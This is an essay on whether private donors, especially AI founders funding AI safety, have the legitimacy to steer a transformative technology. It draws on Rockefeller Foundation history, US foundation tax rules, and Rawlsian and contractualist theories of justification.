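# The Legitimacy of Private Philanthropic Power over Transformative Technology

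## What is philanthropic power, and how large is it now?

Philanthropic power is the ability of a donor to change what other people can do, know or receive by deciding where charitable money goes. In 1933, for example, the trustees of the Rockefeller Foundation agreed to concentrate its natural-science spending on biology, particularly biology that used the tools of physics and chemistry. Warren Weaver, the mathematician who ran the programme, named the field molecular biology in 1938. Historians still argue about how much of the science would have happened without the foundation, but its small, unelected board had set priorities for laboratories in America and Europe.

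Donors now hold a similar position in artificial intelligence. They pay for much of the research on preventing advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, and some also own large stakes in the companies that build those systems. Advanced AI is the main current candidate for a transformative technology, one that changes how people live and work about as much as industrialisation did. These donors' influence over it raises the question of their legitimacy, meaning their standing to make decisions for others. A donor can fund excellent research and still lack that standing. Many political philosophers hold that a state must justify its power with reasons that its subjects could reasonably accept, including those who do worst under it. It is much less clear whether private donors owe anyone the same justification, or who should govern the benefits of a technology they helped to steer.

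Companies also shape other people's options, but their customers can leave and their rivals can undercut them. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, pointed out in Boston Review that a foundation sells nothing and faces no election. Its grantees are best placed to complain about it, but they have a reason not to because they want more grants. Donors can often act without an official's approval, while lobbyists have to persuade an official who can say no.

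Philanthropic power is harder to distinguish from ordinary charity. In a July 2026 public discussion, published by Asterisk as *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Reich said that Bill Gates watched a documentary about a foreign social-studies curriculum while exercising, liked it, and decided to launch a pilot in the United States. Reich said he also has ideas about schools when he exercises, but lacks the money to act on them as Gates did. Alexander Berger, who runs the San Francisco grantmaker Coefficient Giving, disagreed. He argued that large gifts are continuous with small ones, and that both come from a person's wish to improve the world.

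Berger is probably right about motive. But someone who pays for a national pilot decides what the options are, while someone who gives a school $50 adds to a budget that other people have settled. Large gifts also attract other money. In 1953 the Rockefeller Foundation gave the Louisville orchestra $400,000 to commission new music, when no other major foundation paid for composition. *Democracy & Philanthropy* (Abrahamson, Hurst and Shubinski, 2013), a history that the foundation itself published, reports that Ford and others began to pay for it afterwards.

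### Rockefeller's charter, 1910 to 1913

Americans were arguing about this kind of power before the Rockefeller Foundation existed. By 1910 John D. Rockefeller, the founder of Standard Oil, wanted to endow a body with the broad purpose of promoting human well-being. His lawyer, Starr Murphy, thought New York State would readily grant a charter and that a federal one would differ little. Frederick Gates, Rockefeller's chief adviser on giving, preferred to fight for a federal charter in Congress, and a friendly senator introduced the bill in March 1910. A week later the Justice Department filed its brief asking the Supreme Court to break up Standard Oil.

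The timing made people suspect that the foundation was a device for protecting the company, but Abrahamson and colleagues describe much broader objections. Some senators feared that the endowment would outgrow the government's ability to control it. It was rumoured to be $1 billion, when the whole federal budget was $694 million. Critics also predicted that people who lived on the foundation's grants would protest whenever the government prosecuted a company whose shares it owned. The stated purpose was so broad that trustees might decide that monopoly was a form of human progress. The Springfield Republican, a Massachusetts newspaper, worried about a funder rich enough to dictate to the nation's charities. Edward Devine, a prominent figure in organised charity whom Rockefeller's staff might have expected to support them, wanted the government to help choose the trustees. He also wanted the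 foundation to spend its income every year and its capital within a century or so.

Murphy replied that Congress had no need to pick trustees because it would keep the power to amend or repeal the charter, and that officials on the board would come under pressure from constituents who wanted grants. He also argued that a narrow purpose would tie later generations to the wishes of a dead man. These are serious arguments, and versions of them are still in use. They did not persuade Attorney General George Wickersham, who told President Taft that so much money, controlled by so few people for such indefinite purposes, might be "in the highest degree corrupt in its influence".

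In 1911 Rockefeller's side rewrote the bill. The new version capped the endowment at about $100 million and required the foundation to spend all its income. The foundation would also have to spend its capital after 50 years, or after 100 if Congress and two-thirds of the directors agreed. Nine outsiders could veto any new trustee by majority vote. They were the President, the Chief Justice, the president of the Senate, the Speaker of the House, and the heads of Harvard, Yale, Columbia, Johns Hopkins and the University of Chicago.

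Abrahamson and colleagues rightly call these concessions extraordinary, but the veto gave the government less power than it seems to. Only four of the nine people who shared the veto held public office, too few to block anyone by themselves. The other five were university presidents, who could block someone without the officials' support, and Rockefeller had endowed one of their universities.

The House passed the bill in January 1913 by 152 votes to 65, and a Senate committee approved it by 10 to 4, but the session ended before the full Senate voted. Opponents had delayed the bill for three years until time ran out, so it is less exact to say, as accounts of the episode tend to, that Congress turned Rockefeller down. Rockefeller's staff went to New York State instead, where the governor signed a charter in May 1913 with none of the concessions in the federal bill. By its own account, the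 Rockefeller Foundation received gifts of $35 million that year and $65 million the next. The total of $100 million equaled the cap in the abandoned bill.

Reich notes that federal tax incentives for giving date only from 1917. There was hardly any subsidy in 1910, so the foundation's critics were mostly complaining about its power, though one senator did worry that the foundation would help the Rockefeller estate avoid tax.

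In April 1914, militiamen and company guards attacked a camp of striking miners at Ludlow, Colorado, during a dispute with a coal company that the Rockefellers controlled. About twenty people died, many of them children. The Rockefeller Foundation then hired Mackenzie King, a former Canadian labour minister, to study industrial relations, so a donor's charitable money was paying for research on a kind of conflict to which the donor was a party. Congress had by then set up a Commission on Industrial Relations under Frank Walsh, a lawyer from Missouri, and in January 1915 the Walsh Commission opened hearings on the Rockefeller, Carnegie and other foundations. Its first witness, Samuel Untermyer, thought the foundations were ably managed but still wanted federal charters and a limit on their size, which shows that he judged their standing separately from their performance. The commissioners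 split and issued rival reports. The one Walsh signed called for federal licensing of large foundations, with limits on their size and on the income they could accumulate, but Congress did not act on it.

### The rules since 1969

Congress investigated foundations again in the 1950s, when two House committees looked for communist influence in them, and in the 1960s under Wright Patman, a Texas congressman. Patman mainly targeted business owners who placed their companies inside foundations to escape tax. He exaggerated his numbers, but the Treasury also found serious faults in the system in a 1965 report, and Congress passed the Tax Reform Act in 1969.

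The House proposed a 7.5% tax on foundations' investment income. The final act set it at 4%, and the rate today is 1.39%. Senator Albert Gore Sr. proposed limiting every foundation's life to 40 years, but his proposal was defeated. The act did impose a yearly payout (6% at first, 5% now), a 20% limit on a foundation's share of any one business, and bans on self-dealing and lobbying. Only the duty to spend, among the terms Rockefeller had offered in 1911, became law, and in a weaker form. The law does not cap a foundation's size, set an end date or give outsiders a say over its trustees.

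Donors can also choose a vehicle that most of those rules do not cover. An organization qualifies as a public charity if it draws its money from a broad range of sources or does certain kinds of work, such as running a hospital. A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity from which the donor recommends grants. A philanthropic LLC is an ordinary limited liability company that a donor uses for giving.

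| Vehicle | What it must disclose | What it must spend | What it must avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | A public yearly return that lists trustees, assets, donors and grants | About 5% of investment assets a year | Deals with its own donors and managers; lobbying; election campaigns; more than 20% of a business, counting insiders' shares |
| Public charity | A public yearly return, usually without donors' names | No general minimum | Election campaigns; lobbying beyond a limited amount |
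| Donor-advised fund | Only the host charity's return, which does not tie grants to accounts | No minimum | Grants to individuals; benefits to the donor; the same 20% limit on business holdings |
| Philanthropic LLC | Almost nothing about its giving | No minimum | Only what the law forbids to any company |

The payout rule is looser than it sounds. A foundation can count its running costs towards the 5%, as well as grants to donor-advised funds, where the money may then sit for years. The rule also doesn't require a foundation to give outside the donor's own circle. Fortune (2026) reported that most of the 2025 giving by Elon Musk's $16 billion foundation went to another Musk nonprofit.

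Reich calls donor-advised funds a scandal because the donor takes the whole tax deduction at once, there is no deadline for giving the money away, and the host charity earns fees on whatever stays in the account. Berger is less worried, since the average fund pays out about 20% a year, well above foundations' 5%. But hosts do not publish figures for individual accounts, so outsiders can't tell whether a minority of quick spenders is raising the average while many accounts sit dormant.

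An LLC can make grants, buy shares in start-ups and lobby from the same funds, and it does not have to give the public a list of its grants. In exchange for this freedom, its owner gets no tax deduction for putting money in, only for what the company later gives to a charity.

### What the public pays

Reich repeats a story about the financier George Soros, who is said to have ended an argument at his foundation by saying that the money was his. A junior employee, who did not stay at the foundation long afterward, objected that about half of it would otherwise be in the Treasury. The share that would otherwise have gone to taxes varies greatly by donor.

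Take a founder who in 2026 gives $100 million in listed shares to a public charity or a donor-advised fund. She paid almost nothing for the shares and has owned them for more than a year. Suppose that she also has $400 million of ordinary income that year. If she sold the shares she would owe capital gains tax at 20%, plus a 3.8% tax on investment income. By giving them away she owes neither, and the charity can sell them tax-free. She can also deduct their full market value from her income, within three limits:

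- The deduction for gifts of this kind cannot exceed 30% of her income for the year. Here that is $120 million, so she is clear of it.
- Since the start of 2026, giving up to the first 0.5% of income earns no deduction. Here that costs her $2 million of the deduction.
- Also since the start of 2026, each dollar of deduction saves a top-bracket taxpayer at most 35 cents, although her top rate is 37%.

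The federal subsidy then comes to:

- Capital gains tax avoided: $100 million × 23.8% = $23.8 million
- Income tax saved: $98 million × 35% = $34.3 million
- Total: $58.1 million

The gift costs her $41.9 million compared with selling the shares and keeping the proceeds. The junior employee's estimate was, if anything, a little low. Berger puts the subsidy for a top-bracket donor at close to two to one. These figures work out to about $1.40 of public money for each dollar of her own, and including state taxes would raise that ratio.

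But few founders have $400 million in ordinary income. If her income comes from selling other long-held shares, taxed at 20%, the deduction saves her only about $18.5 million and the total falls to $42.3 million. If her income is $20 million a year, the 30% limit lets her deduct $6 million a year. Unused deductions expire after five more years, so she can deduct only about $36 million of the $100 million. And if she would otherwise have kept the shares until she died, her heirs would have avoided income tax on the gain anyway (though not estate tax), so it is hard to count the $23.8 million as tax lost because of her gift.

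If the founder gives to a private foundation instead, the yearly limit on her deduction drops to 20% of her income, and if the shares are not listed on a stock exchange, she can deduct only what she paid for them, which is almost nothing. Anyone with shares in a company that has not yet gone public therefore has a strong reason to use a donor-advised fund. This also helps explain why Berger thinks the treatment of appreciated stock and the general structure of the deduction favor the rich more than donor-advised funds do. Jeff Bezos has made gifts like the founder's. Fortune reported that he gave away $198.9 million of Amazon stock in two days, including shares he had held since 1994.

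### The present scale

More than 100,000 American private foundations held over $1.2 trillion in 2021 and granted over $90 billion, according to Jeremy McKey's *A New Age of Trillionaire Philanthropy Is Coming. Democracies Should Be Wary* (2025). Berger estimates that donor-advised funds hold roughly another $300 billion. LLCs have no comparable total because they are not required to report one.

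McKey thinks that the very richest are moving away from foundations. Most of the foundations with more than $10 billion are named after dead donors, while living donors have turned to LLCs, as Mark Zuckerberg did, or to donor-advised funds. He expects "trillionaire philanthropy" to be more opaque and more personal than earlier philanthropy, and possibly hostile to democracy. Carnegie, Rockefeller and Gates built institutions, but the next donors may see institutions as obstacles and regard their own companies as their real gift to humanity.

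The claim about vehicles is stronger than the claim about beliefs, which rests heavily on two men, Musk and the investor Marc Andreessen. McKey concedes that Musk's views are hard to pin down. The claim about beliefs also fits poorly with the following year, when the largest new pool of individual charitable money came from AI founders who had promised to give away most of their wealth.

The usual figure for that new money is $37 billion a year. It comes from Nan Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, an essay by the head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, who calls it napkin math. She adds up three pools:

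- The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI. At a company valuation of $850 billion, that is about $220 billion.
- Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their wealth. If they own 13% of a company worth $900 billion, that is about $90 billion.
- Anthropic's employees have put shares into donor-advised funds or will do so. An earlier estimate of $20 billion to $40 billion dated from a valuation of $350 billion, and Ransohoff raises it to about $60 billion.

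The total is $370 billion, and she assumes that donors will want to spend 10% of it a year. If the companies' valuations double and donors aim for 15%, the target would be around $100 billion a year.

Berger's estimate of about $40 billion is not independent. TNW, a technology news site, called it essentially Ransohoff's model restated by the organisation likely to benefit most. Anthropic's share listing allowed a better check. It valued the company at $1.5 trillion, and the Associated Press, in a report carried by KSL, put the founders' pledge at $112 billion. That is only about a quarter more than Ransohoff's figure, although the company's value had risen by two-thirds, so the founders must own nearer 9% of it than 13%. Her total holds up because she overestimated the founders' stake but used a lower company valuation.

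The 10% payout rate is less certain. Ransohoff defends it by noting that foundations pay out 5% to 9% a year on average and donor-advised funds 20% to 25%. At 5%, the same assets would yield $18.5 billion. Reich is more doubtful, because in earlier waves of wealth the rich gave away only 1% or 1.5% a year. That comparison seems fair for the founders, who still own the shares they have pledged, but much less fair for the OpenAI Foundation, a charity that already owns its stake. Whatever the rate, the money will take time to arrive. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. In a forecasting model called *AI safety philanthropic capital*, the money from both the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders becomes available mainly from 2028.

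$37 billion is modest compared with total American giving. Americans gave $617.2 billion in 2025, so it would add about 6%. Berger compares it to the 2025 cuts to US foreign aid, which were about as large, and Reich points out that government budgets are far larger than all of this giving.

National totals are a poor measure of philanthropic power, though, because donors exercise it over particular fields, and these donors care much more about a few fields than the rest. Ransohoff's lower figure is 37 times the roughly $1 billion a year that Coefficient Giving spends on all its causes, from malaria to farm animals to AI safety.

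## What does justification to the worst-off demand of a state?

Critics who ask donors to justify their power usually borrow a standard that philosophers designed for governments, but "justification" can refer to several standards. John Rawls, the American philosopher whose work still shapes the subject, proposed two. His liberal principle of legitimacy concerns when a state may coerce people who disagree with it, and his difference principle concerns how a society may distribute its advantages. Thomas Nagel and T. M. Scanlon developed another test, which compares individual people's complaints one at a time. A government can meet one of these standards and fail another. A dictator might run the economy to the greatest benefit of the poor and still have no right to rule, and a legitimate parliament can pass a budget that does very little for the poor.

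### The liberal principle of legitimacy

Rawls set out this principle in *Political Liberalism* (1993), where he wrote that citizens use political power properly only when they use it under a constitution whose essentials they can reasonably expect all other citizens, as free and equal people, to endorse. The essentials are the structure of government and the basic rights. The principle does not require actual consent or cover every law, but it does limit which reasons count on fundamental questions. Rawls explained in *Public Reason Revisited* that people should offer each other reasons "addressed to citizens as citizens", rather than the whole truth as they see it through their religion or philosophy.

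The argument starts from Rawls's claim, quoted in *Reasonable pluralism and the domain of the political*, that political power "is always coercive power", because sanctions back the law. Most people are born into a state they cannot easily leave. Rawls adds that people who are free to think for themselves end up with different religions and moral philosophies, many of them perfectly reasonable, so a government can't attribute the disagreement to ignorance or bad faith. If it based the constitution on one doctrine, it would force everyone else to live by a view they could reasonably deny. A church can ask its members to accept its doctrine because they can leave, which is why the principle applies first to states.

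Rawls's account of legitimacy gives the worst-off rather little, since the state owes them only the same justification it owes everybody. Rawls counted a social minimum that meets basic needs as a constitutional essential, but he left out the difference principle because he thought reasonable people would go on disputing it. David Estlund, in *The Survival of Egalitarian Justice*, takes *Political Liberalism* to be a theory of legitimacy that presupposes Rawls's earlier theory of justice and leaves it unrevised. If he is right, a state can fall well short of justice to the poor and still have the right to make law.

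### The difference principle

The earlier theory, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), is more demanding. Equal basic liberties come before everything else, and fair equality of opportunity comes next. Once a society has secured both, the difference principle requires social and economic inequalities to benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. A surgeon may earn ten times a porter's wage if the extra pay leads to better care for the least advantaged and no other arrangement would do more for them.

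Other people's gains, however large or numerous, don't outweigh the claims of the worst-off. In his 1977 lecture *The Justification of Equality*, Nagel imagines a choice between making a thousand poor people somewhat better off and making two thousand middle-class people considerably better off. Under the difference principle, the poor come first. The comparison is between the life prospects of typical members of each class, so one bad month does not put a rich person among the worst-off.

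Rawls applied the difference principle only to the basic structure, his name for the major institutions that together distribute rights, duties and advantages. These institutions shape people's prospects from birth, before they have chosen anything, and the state writes or enforces most of their rules. The principle does not apply to private choices such as a mother buying her own child a bicycle.

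Rawls gave two arguments for justifying a society's rules to its worst-off members. First, talent, class and upbringing affect how people's lives go, and nobody deserves their share of these, so he thought the resulting advantages needed a defence that the people with least could accept. Second, he imagined people choosing the rules of their society behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing who they would be or how likely they were to be anyone in particular. Rawls thought they would choose cautiously, picking the rules that made the worst position as good as possible, a strategy called maximin.

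Nagel shares Rawls's sympathies but finds neither argument decisive. The argument from luck assumes that inequalities need a defence. Even if an inequality must benefit everyone, several arrangements might do so, and preferring the one that is best for the worst-off requires a further egalitarian premise. Nagel points out that the veil of ignorance also assumes what it is meant to establish, because it guarantees that claims are weighed by their urgency and not by how many people have them.

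### Complaints, one person at a time

Nagel's own defence does not use the veil. He would look at each outcome from each person's point of view and choose the one that is "least unacceptable to the person to whom it is most unacceptable". In his example, a parent of two children must choose between moving to a city and a suburb. The city has treatment and special schooling for one child, who has a painful disability. The other child is healthy and loves sport and nature, and would have a happy life in the suburb but a disagreeable one in the city. Nagel stipulates that the healthy child would gain substantially more from the suburb than the disabled child would from the city. He still thinks it is more urgent to help the disabled child, and that adding a second healthy child would not make it less urgent, though other considerations might outweigh the urgency. He argues that this is because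 moral concern comes from imagining oneself in other people's positions, which a person can do for only one of them at a time.

Scanlon turned this kind of comparison into a general account of right and wrong. According to his 1998 book, *What We Owe to Each Other*, an act is wrong if it would break any set of principles for general behaviour that nobody could reasonably reject. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains, someone burdened by a proposed principle has a reason to object, but if she is reasonable she withdraws her objection when every alternative would burden somebody else more heavily. Each person can object only on her own behalf, so many people with small complaints can't combine them to outweigh one person's large complaint.

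Darwall explains in *Contractualism, Root and Branch* that a person's welfare matters here because she could reasonably reject an argument that gave it no weight. But she can also object on other grounds. Suppose a lawn survives as long as no more than 10% of people walk on it. Someone may object to a rule that lets only a privileged racial group walk there, even if she would rather nobody did.

Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, calls this form of justification interactive, because each person's reasons have to hold up when compared with everyone else's. He contrasts it with the view of Gerald Gaus, a philosopher who wanted far fewer moral requirements. For Gaus, a rule is justifiable if every citizen has reason, by her own standards, to prefer it to having no rule. A single citizen who thinks the poor don't deserve help can then block a duty to help them. Both men claim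 to offer justification to everyone, so the phrase is of little use unless we know which version is meant.

Neither Nagel's test nor Scanlon's is specifically about governments. But Scanlon judges general principles rather than single acts, because people care about the combined effect of many acts and about being able to rely on how others will behave. A government is the most obvious example of a body that sets general rules for people who never agreed to them.

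### A worked example

Suppose that a society has three groups of equal size. A typical life in the bottom group scores 10, in the middle group 40 and in the top group 100. There is also a 2% chance of a catastrophe that would leave everyone at 0. The government can afford one of three policies:

- Policy A raises the groups to 16, 42 and 100.
- Policy B raises them to 12, 60 and 140.
- Policy C leaves them where they are but halves the risk, to 1%.

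The standards disagree about which to choose:

| Standard | Choice |
|---|---|
| Highest sum of expected welfare | B |
| Difference principle | A |
| Complaints before the risk resolves, by size alone | B |
| Complaints before the risk resolves, worse-off people first | A |
| Complaints after the risk resolves | C |

Each group's expected level is its score multiplied by the chance of avoiding the catastrophe, which is 98% under A and B and 99% under C. For the bottom group under A, this is 16 × 0.98 = 15.68.

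| | Bottom | Middle | Top | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 9.80 | 39.20 | 98.00 | 147.00 |
| A | 15.68 | 41.16 | 98.00 | 154.84 |
| B | 11.76 | 58.80 | 137.20 | 207.76 |
| C | 9.90 | 39.60 | 99.00 | 148.50 |

A government that maximizes total expected welfare would pick B, which scores highest in the last column, while one that follows the difference principle would pick A, which scores highest in the bottom group's column. C is barely better than doing nothing by either standard.

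Before anyone knows whether the catastrophe will come, a person's complaint against a policy is the gap between what she expects from it and what she would expect from the policy that suits her best.

| | Bottom | Middle | Top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against A | none | 17.64 | 39.20 |
| Against B | 3.92 | none | none |
| Against C | 5.78 | 19.20 | 38.20 |

The largest complaint against B is only 3.92, so B wins if only the size of complaints matters. Comparing people one by one therefore doesn't necessarily protect the poor. It favors whoever has most at stake, which here is the top group. A wins only if a point lost at the bottom counts for more than ten times as much as a point lost at the top. Measuring gains in proportion to what people have would still favor B, because choosing A over B gives the bottom group a third more, while choosing B over A gives the middle group 43% more and the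 top group 40% more. Nagel's simplest rule favors A because it ranks any gain to a worse-off person above any gain to someone better off, but he thought the rule implausible when the gain at the bottom is very small.

No weighting can make C the better choice at this stage, because everyone expects more from B. Halving the risk is worth only 0.1 to the bottom group, because it has a 1% chance of saving a life that scores 10. The same protection is worth ten times as much to the top group, who have ten times as much to lose. The bottom group would gain more from halving the risk than from A only if the original risk were above about 55%.

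The comparison looks very different once the risk has resolved. Of 100 equally likely futures, 98 have no catastrophe, one has a catastrophe whatever the government does, and one has a catastrophe unless the government chose C. If it chose A or B, then in that last future the bottom group loses 10, the middle group 40 and the top group 100 compared with C, and all of them are left at 0. If it chose C, people in the 98 futures without a catastrophe can complain only that they missed a gain, of 6 for the bottom group, 20 for the middle and 40 for the top. C therefore wins if we compare the size of complaints, because the largest complaint against it is 40, while the largest against A or B is 100. C also wins if the worst-off come first, because nobody is worse off than the people at 0.

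The two readings differ only over whether to multiply by the 1%. Judging beforehand shrinks a ruined person's complaint to a hundredth of its size, while judging afterwards counts it in full. But anyone who counts complaints in full ignores probability, and would choose C just as readily if it removed a risk of one in a billion. Aaron James, in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012), treats this as a dilemma for Scanlon's whole approach. If people may object on the basis of actual outcomes, most public policy becomes hard to justify, since nearly all of it puts somebody at risk. If they may object only on the basis of expected outcomes, it is unclear how the approach differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. James prefers to judge beforehand.

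Scanlon originally judged by outcomes, and the appeal of doing so is clearer when someone is sure to be hurt. The philosopher Johann Frick imagines a million children threatened by a deadly virus. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a limp. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. Every child might prefer the second vaccine beforehand, yet about 1,000 children will die if doctors use it, and each of them has a far stronger complaint than a child with a limp. In the three-group example, by contrast, there will most likely be no victims. Someone who judges by foreseeable outcomes could reasonably discount a complaint that has a 99% chance of never arising, in which case C no longer comes out ahead.

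In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, Bastian Steuwer suggests a middle position. He would discount a complaint by the objective chance of harm, but not by uncertainty that only reflects people's ignorance. The source of the 2% therefore matters. If a dam is already either cracked or sound and nobody has checked, the objective chance of a flood may be close to 1 or close to 0.

Another objection to judging beforehand, made in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, is that it cannot explain why society owes compensation to the people harmed by a permitted risk. After this particular catastrophe, though, there would be nothing to pay them with. The expected figures may also leave out the value of assurance, which Scanlon thinks people have strong reason to want, over and above the effects of any single act. He mainly means protection from what other people might do, which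 would cover a man-made catastrophe. But C would be as good as A for the bottom group only if the assurance were worth 5.78 points to them, more than half of everything they have.

### Who are the worst-off?

So far the worst-off have been the bottom group in one society, as they were for Rawls, who later rejected a global difference principle. Some philosophers defend that restriction on the grounds that a state coerces its own citizens and so owes them a justification it does not owe to foreigners. *Global Justice in a Globalizing World* replies that this overlooks the coercion exercised by global institutions and rules. It argues that these together determine people's basic life prospects, so they must ensure that everyone can secure basic capacities, which takes at least some minimum of food, water, shelter, education and health care. This is much less than a global difference principle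 would require.

The same principle can select a different policy depending on which group counts as the worst-off. Suppose the example includes a fourth group, living abroad at a level of 3, whom policies A and B do not reach but the catastrophe would. Their expected level is 2.94 under A or B and 2.97 under C. If they count as the worst-off, strict priority selects C instead of A, even though they gain only 0.03 points and the bottom group at home loses 5.78. Few people would defend that exchange, and a policy that raised the group abroad from 3 to 4 would help them far more than C.

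It is harder to say whether future people count among the worst-off. They can't vote or bargain, and they may turn out poorer than anyone alive today. But if a catastrophe ends humanity, later generations never exist, and it is unclear who then has a complaint. The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that large policies also affect who is born, so people in a depleted future might owe their existence to the policy that depleted it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists future people and animals among those whom Scanlon's theory seems to leave out. Rawls did not think the difference principle could work across time, because later generations can do nothing for earlier ones, who are often poorer. He proposed a separate rule for future people, which requires each generation to save enough to keep just institutions going.

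Adding up welfare makes it easier to include future people. Suppose that B's gains last for one generation, and that every later generation has welfare levels of 10, 40 and 100 unless the catastrophe has happened. C then adds 1.5 points for each later generation and overtakes B after about 40 of them. If B's gains are permanent, C never catches up, because each new generation benefits from B too. Counting future people helps C only if its protection outlasts the benefits of the alternatives.

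### Objections from Harsanyi, Nozick and Parfit

The economist John Harsanyi used a veil of ignorance before Rawls did and drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that people who don't know who they will be should assume an equal chance of being each person, and should therefore choose the rules with the highest average welfare. In the example, they would choose B, where the expected average is 69.3, against 51.6 under A. In 1975 he mocked maximin with the case of a New Yorker who takes a dull, badly paid job at home instead of a much better one in Chicago because the plane might crash.

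Rawls did not recommend maximin for everyday decisions. He thought it suited one unusual choice, which people make once for their whole lives, with no basis for estimating probabilities, and with a safe option that guarantees a tolerable minimum. His refusal to assume equal chances is the weakest part of this defence. His better reply was that people must be able to keep the agreement. Under B, the bottom group has to stay at 12 when it could have had 16, so that people who already have much more can gain. Rawls doubted that anyone could honestly promise in advance to accept such terms. Neither man quite answers Nagel's prior question of why a choice that people would make in ignorance should determine what is right.

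Robert Nozick objects on grounds of liberty. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) he asked readers to start from whatever distribution they think just. A million people then each pay 25 cents to see Wilt Chamberlain play basketball, and he ends the season $250,000 richer. They all acted freely with money that was rightfully theirs, but the original distribution no longer holds, and a state could maintain it only by repeatedly interfering with choices that wronged nobody. For Nozick, people are entitled to whatever they acquire justly or receive through free exchange or gift, even if the worst-off gain nothing from it.

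Rawls can answer that the difference principle shapes the rules of tax, property and inheritance in advance. Chamberlain's fans hand over their quarters in a society that already taxes high earnings, and he was never entitled to the part that goes in tax. Nozick would reply that this assumes the state may set the terms of ownership with the poor in mind, which he denies. But property rules need a justification too, and people who end up with nothing under them have an obvious reason to object. Nagel takes a middle position. He accepts that rights limit what a state may do for the sake of equality, but thinks a morality based only on rights leaves out too much, because it gives no weight to how things turn out for people.

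Parfit accepted helping the badly off but rejected the rule against adding different people's complaints together. Suppose that everyone will die at 30 unless we act. We can either let one woman, Blue, live to 70 or give five more years each to her and to a million others. Blue loses 35 years under the second option, and nobody else loses more than five under the first, so comparing complaints one by one favours giving Blue her 40 years. Parfit called that conclusion "clearly false". He would let people combine their complaints and would give extra weight to those of people who are worse off. Nagel had already conceded part of this. He found it very hard to believe that numbers don't count when severe hardship for some people competes with lesser but still substantial hardship for many more.

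The better-off can also object that these standards ask too much of them. Elizabeth Ashford, whom Scanlon quotes, concludes that Scanlon's test leads to an exceedingly demanding duty to help people in need. Scanlon accepts that this is a problem, but adds that talk of sacrifice draws attention to people who have something to give up and away from those who will go without if they keep it. Nagel suspected that in the world as it is, either the rich or the destitute could reasonably reject any principle of aid. If he is right, a state cannot fully justify itself to everyone and can only get as close as possible.

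### Standards for institutions that are not states

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane ask what would give bodies such as the World Trade Organization the right to rule. Their standard is less demanding than justice, for two reasons. People disagree too much about what justice requires, and progress towards it depends on working institutions, so supporting only those that are already just would be self-defeating.

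They also reject the usual tests for states. Global institutions don't claim a monopoly on force or try to do everything that governments do, and there is no world public that could control them democratically. The consent of states is a poor substitute, because many states are tyrannies and weak democracies can hardly afford to stay out. Rich democracies answer to their own citizens, so an institution that answers to them may act against "the interests of the world's worst-off people". Buchanan and Keohane propose a combined standard instead:

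- **Democratic consent:** democratic states that respect rights continue to support the institution.
- **Minimal moral acceptability:** it does not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, including physical security, liberty and subsistence.
- **Comparative benefit:** no feasible alternative would provide significantly greater benefits without excessive costs of transition.
- **Integrity:** its conduct broadly matches its stated goals and procedures. They cite the United Nations programme that let Iraq sell oil for food, in which more than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks.
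- **Openness to challenge:** outsiders can get the information they need to judge it, and can dispute whom it answers to and for what.

Buchanan and Keohane treat most of these as matters of degree, so an institution might be allowed to fall short on one if its benefits were great and the alternatives bad. They put particular weight on openness because outsiders usually can't observe the rest directly. If a seller won't let a buyer take a used car to a mechanic, the buyer will assume that something is wrong with it. Buchanan and Keohane think people should draw the same conclusion about an institution that keeps withholding information. They don't think accountability is enough by itself. The World Bank, for example, has long been highly accountable to its biggest donor countries.

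They also warn against "duty dumping", or assuming that an institution has a duty to solve a problem just because it has the money and nobody else is acting. Anyone who thinks a rich institution owes help to the worst-off has to show where that duty comes from. Keohane later adapted the standard for places that lack both strong government and a genuine democratic public. Whether any of it binds private donors is a separate question.

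Under this standard, an institution facing the three policies could choose B or C and keep its right to rule, provided that it respected basic rights and gave its reasons in public. It would also have to let the bottom group, or people working on its behalf, see the figures and argue for A.

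## Do these standards apply to private donors?

Rawls applied his principles of justice directly to the basic structure of society, not to donors. He thought that associations such as churches, universities and firms only had to stay within the limits that a just basic structure sets. A church can't take away a heretic's civil rights, but it doesn't have to elect its bishops or make their pay satisfy the difference principle. By the same reasoning, a foundation that obeys the law may spend its whole income on classical music.

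He had two reasons for this. First, people who sell a house or leave money to a nephew can't tell how their choice, combined with millions of others, will affect the distribution of wealth, so only institutions such as tax and inheritance law can correct the combined effect. Second, while institutions do this, individuals are free to pursue whatever they care about. Halliday (2013), in *Justice, Institutions, and Luck*, describes this as a division of moral labour between institutions and personal conduct.

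*Institutions and Social Justice* explains that, on this view, individuals mostly have to comply with and support just institutions, and are not responsible for reducing inequality themselves. But Rawls added a duty to help create just institutions where none exist, provided that this requires little sacrifice. That proviso severely limits the duty for most people, but very few things are much of a sacrifice for someone with $10 billion. Even a strict follower of Rawls should therefore expect more of her than of most people.

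Rawls's reasons also fit a household much better than a large foundation. A foundation with programme officers and evaluators has no private life to protect, and it often has a good idea of what its grants will do and may have announced the effect in advance. The division of labour makes sense only if the institutions are doing their share, which in most countries they are not.

### Effects as deep as a law's

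Rawls had justified his focus on the basic structure by its profound effects on people's lives. In *Where the Action Is* (1997), the philosopher G. A. Cohen attacked the restriction on the ground that family habits or customs about pay can also have profound effects, without any legal coercion. If the basic structure includes only legally coercive institutions, the restriction looks arbitrary. If it includes whatever has profound effects, Rawls can't exempt a good deal of private conduct from his principles.

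Cohen was mainly thinking of high earners. He asked why a surgeon who sincerely accepted the difference principle would hold out for ten times a porter's wage.

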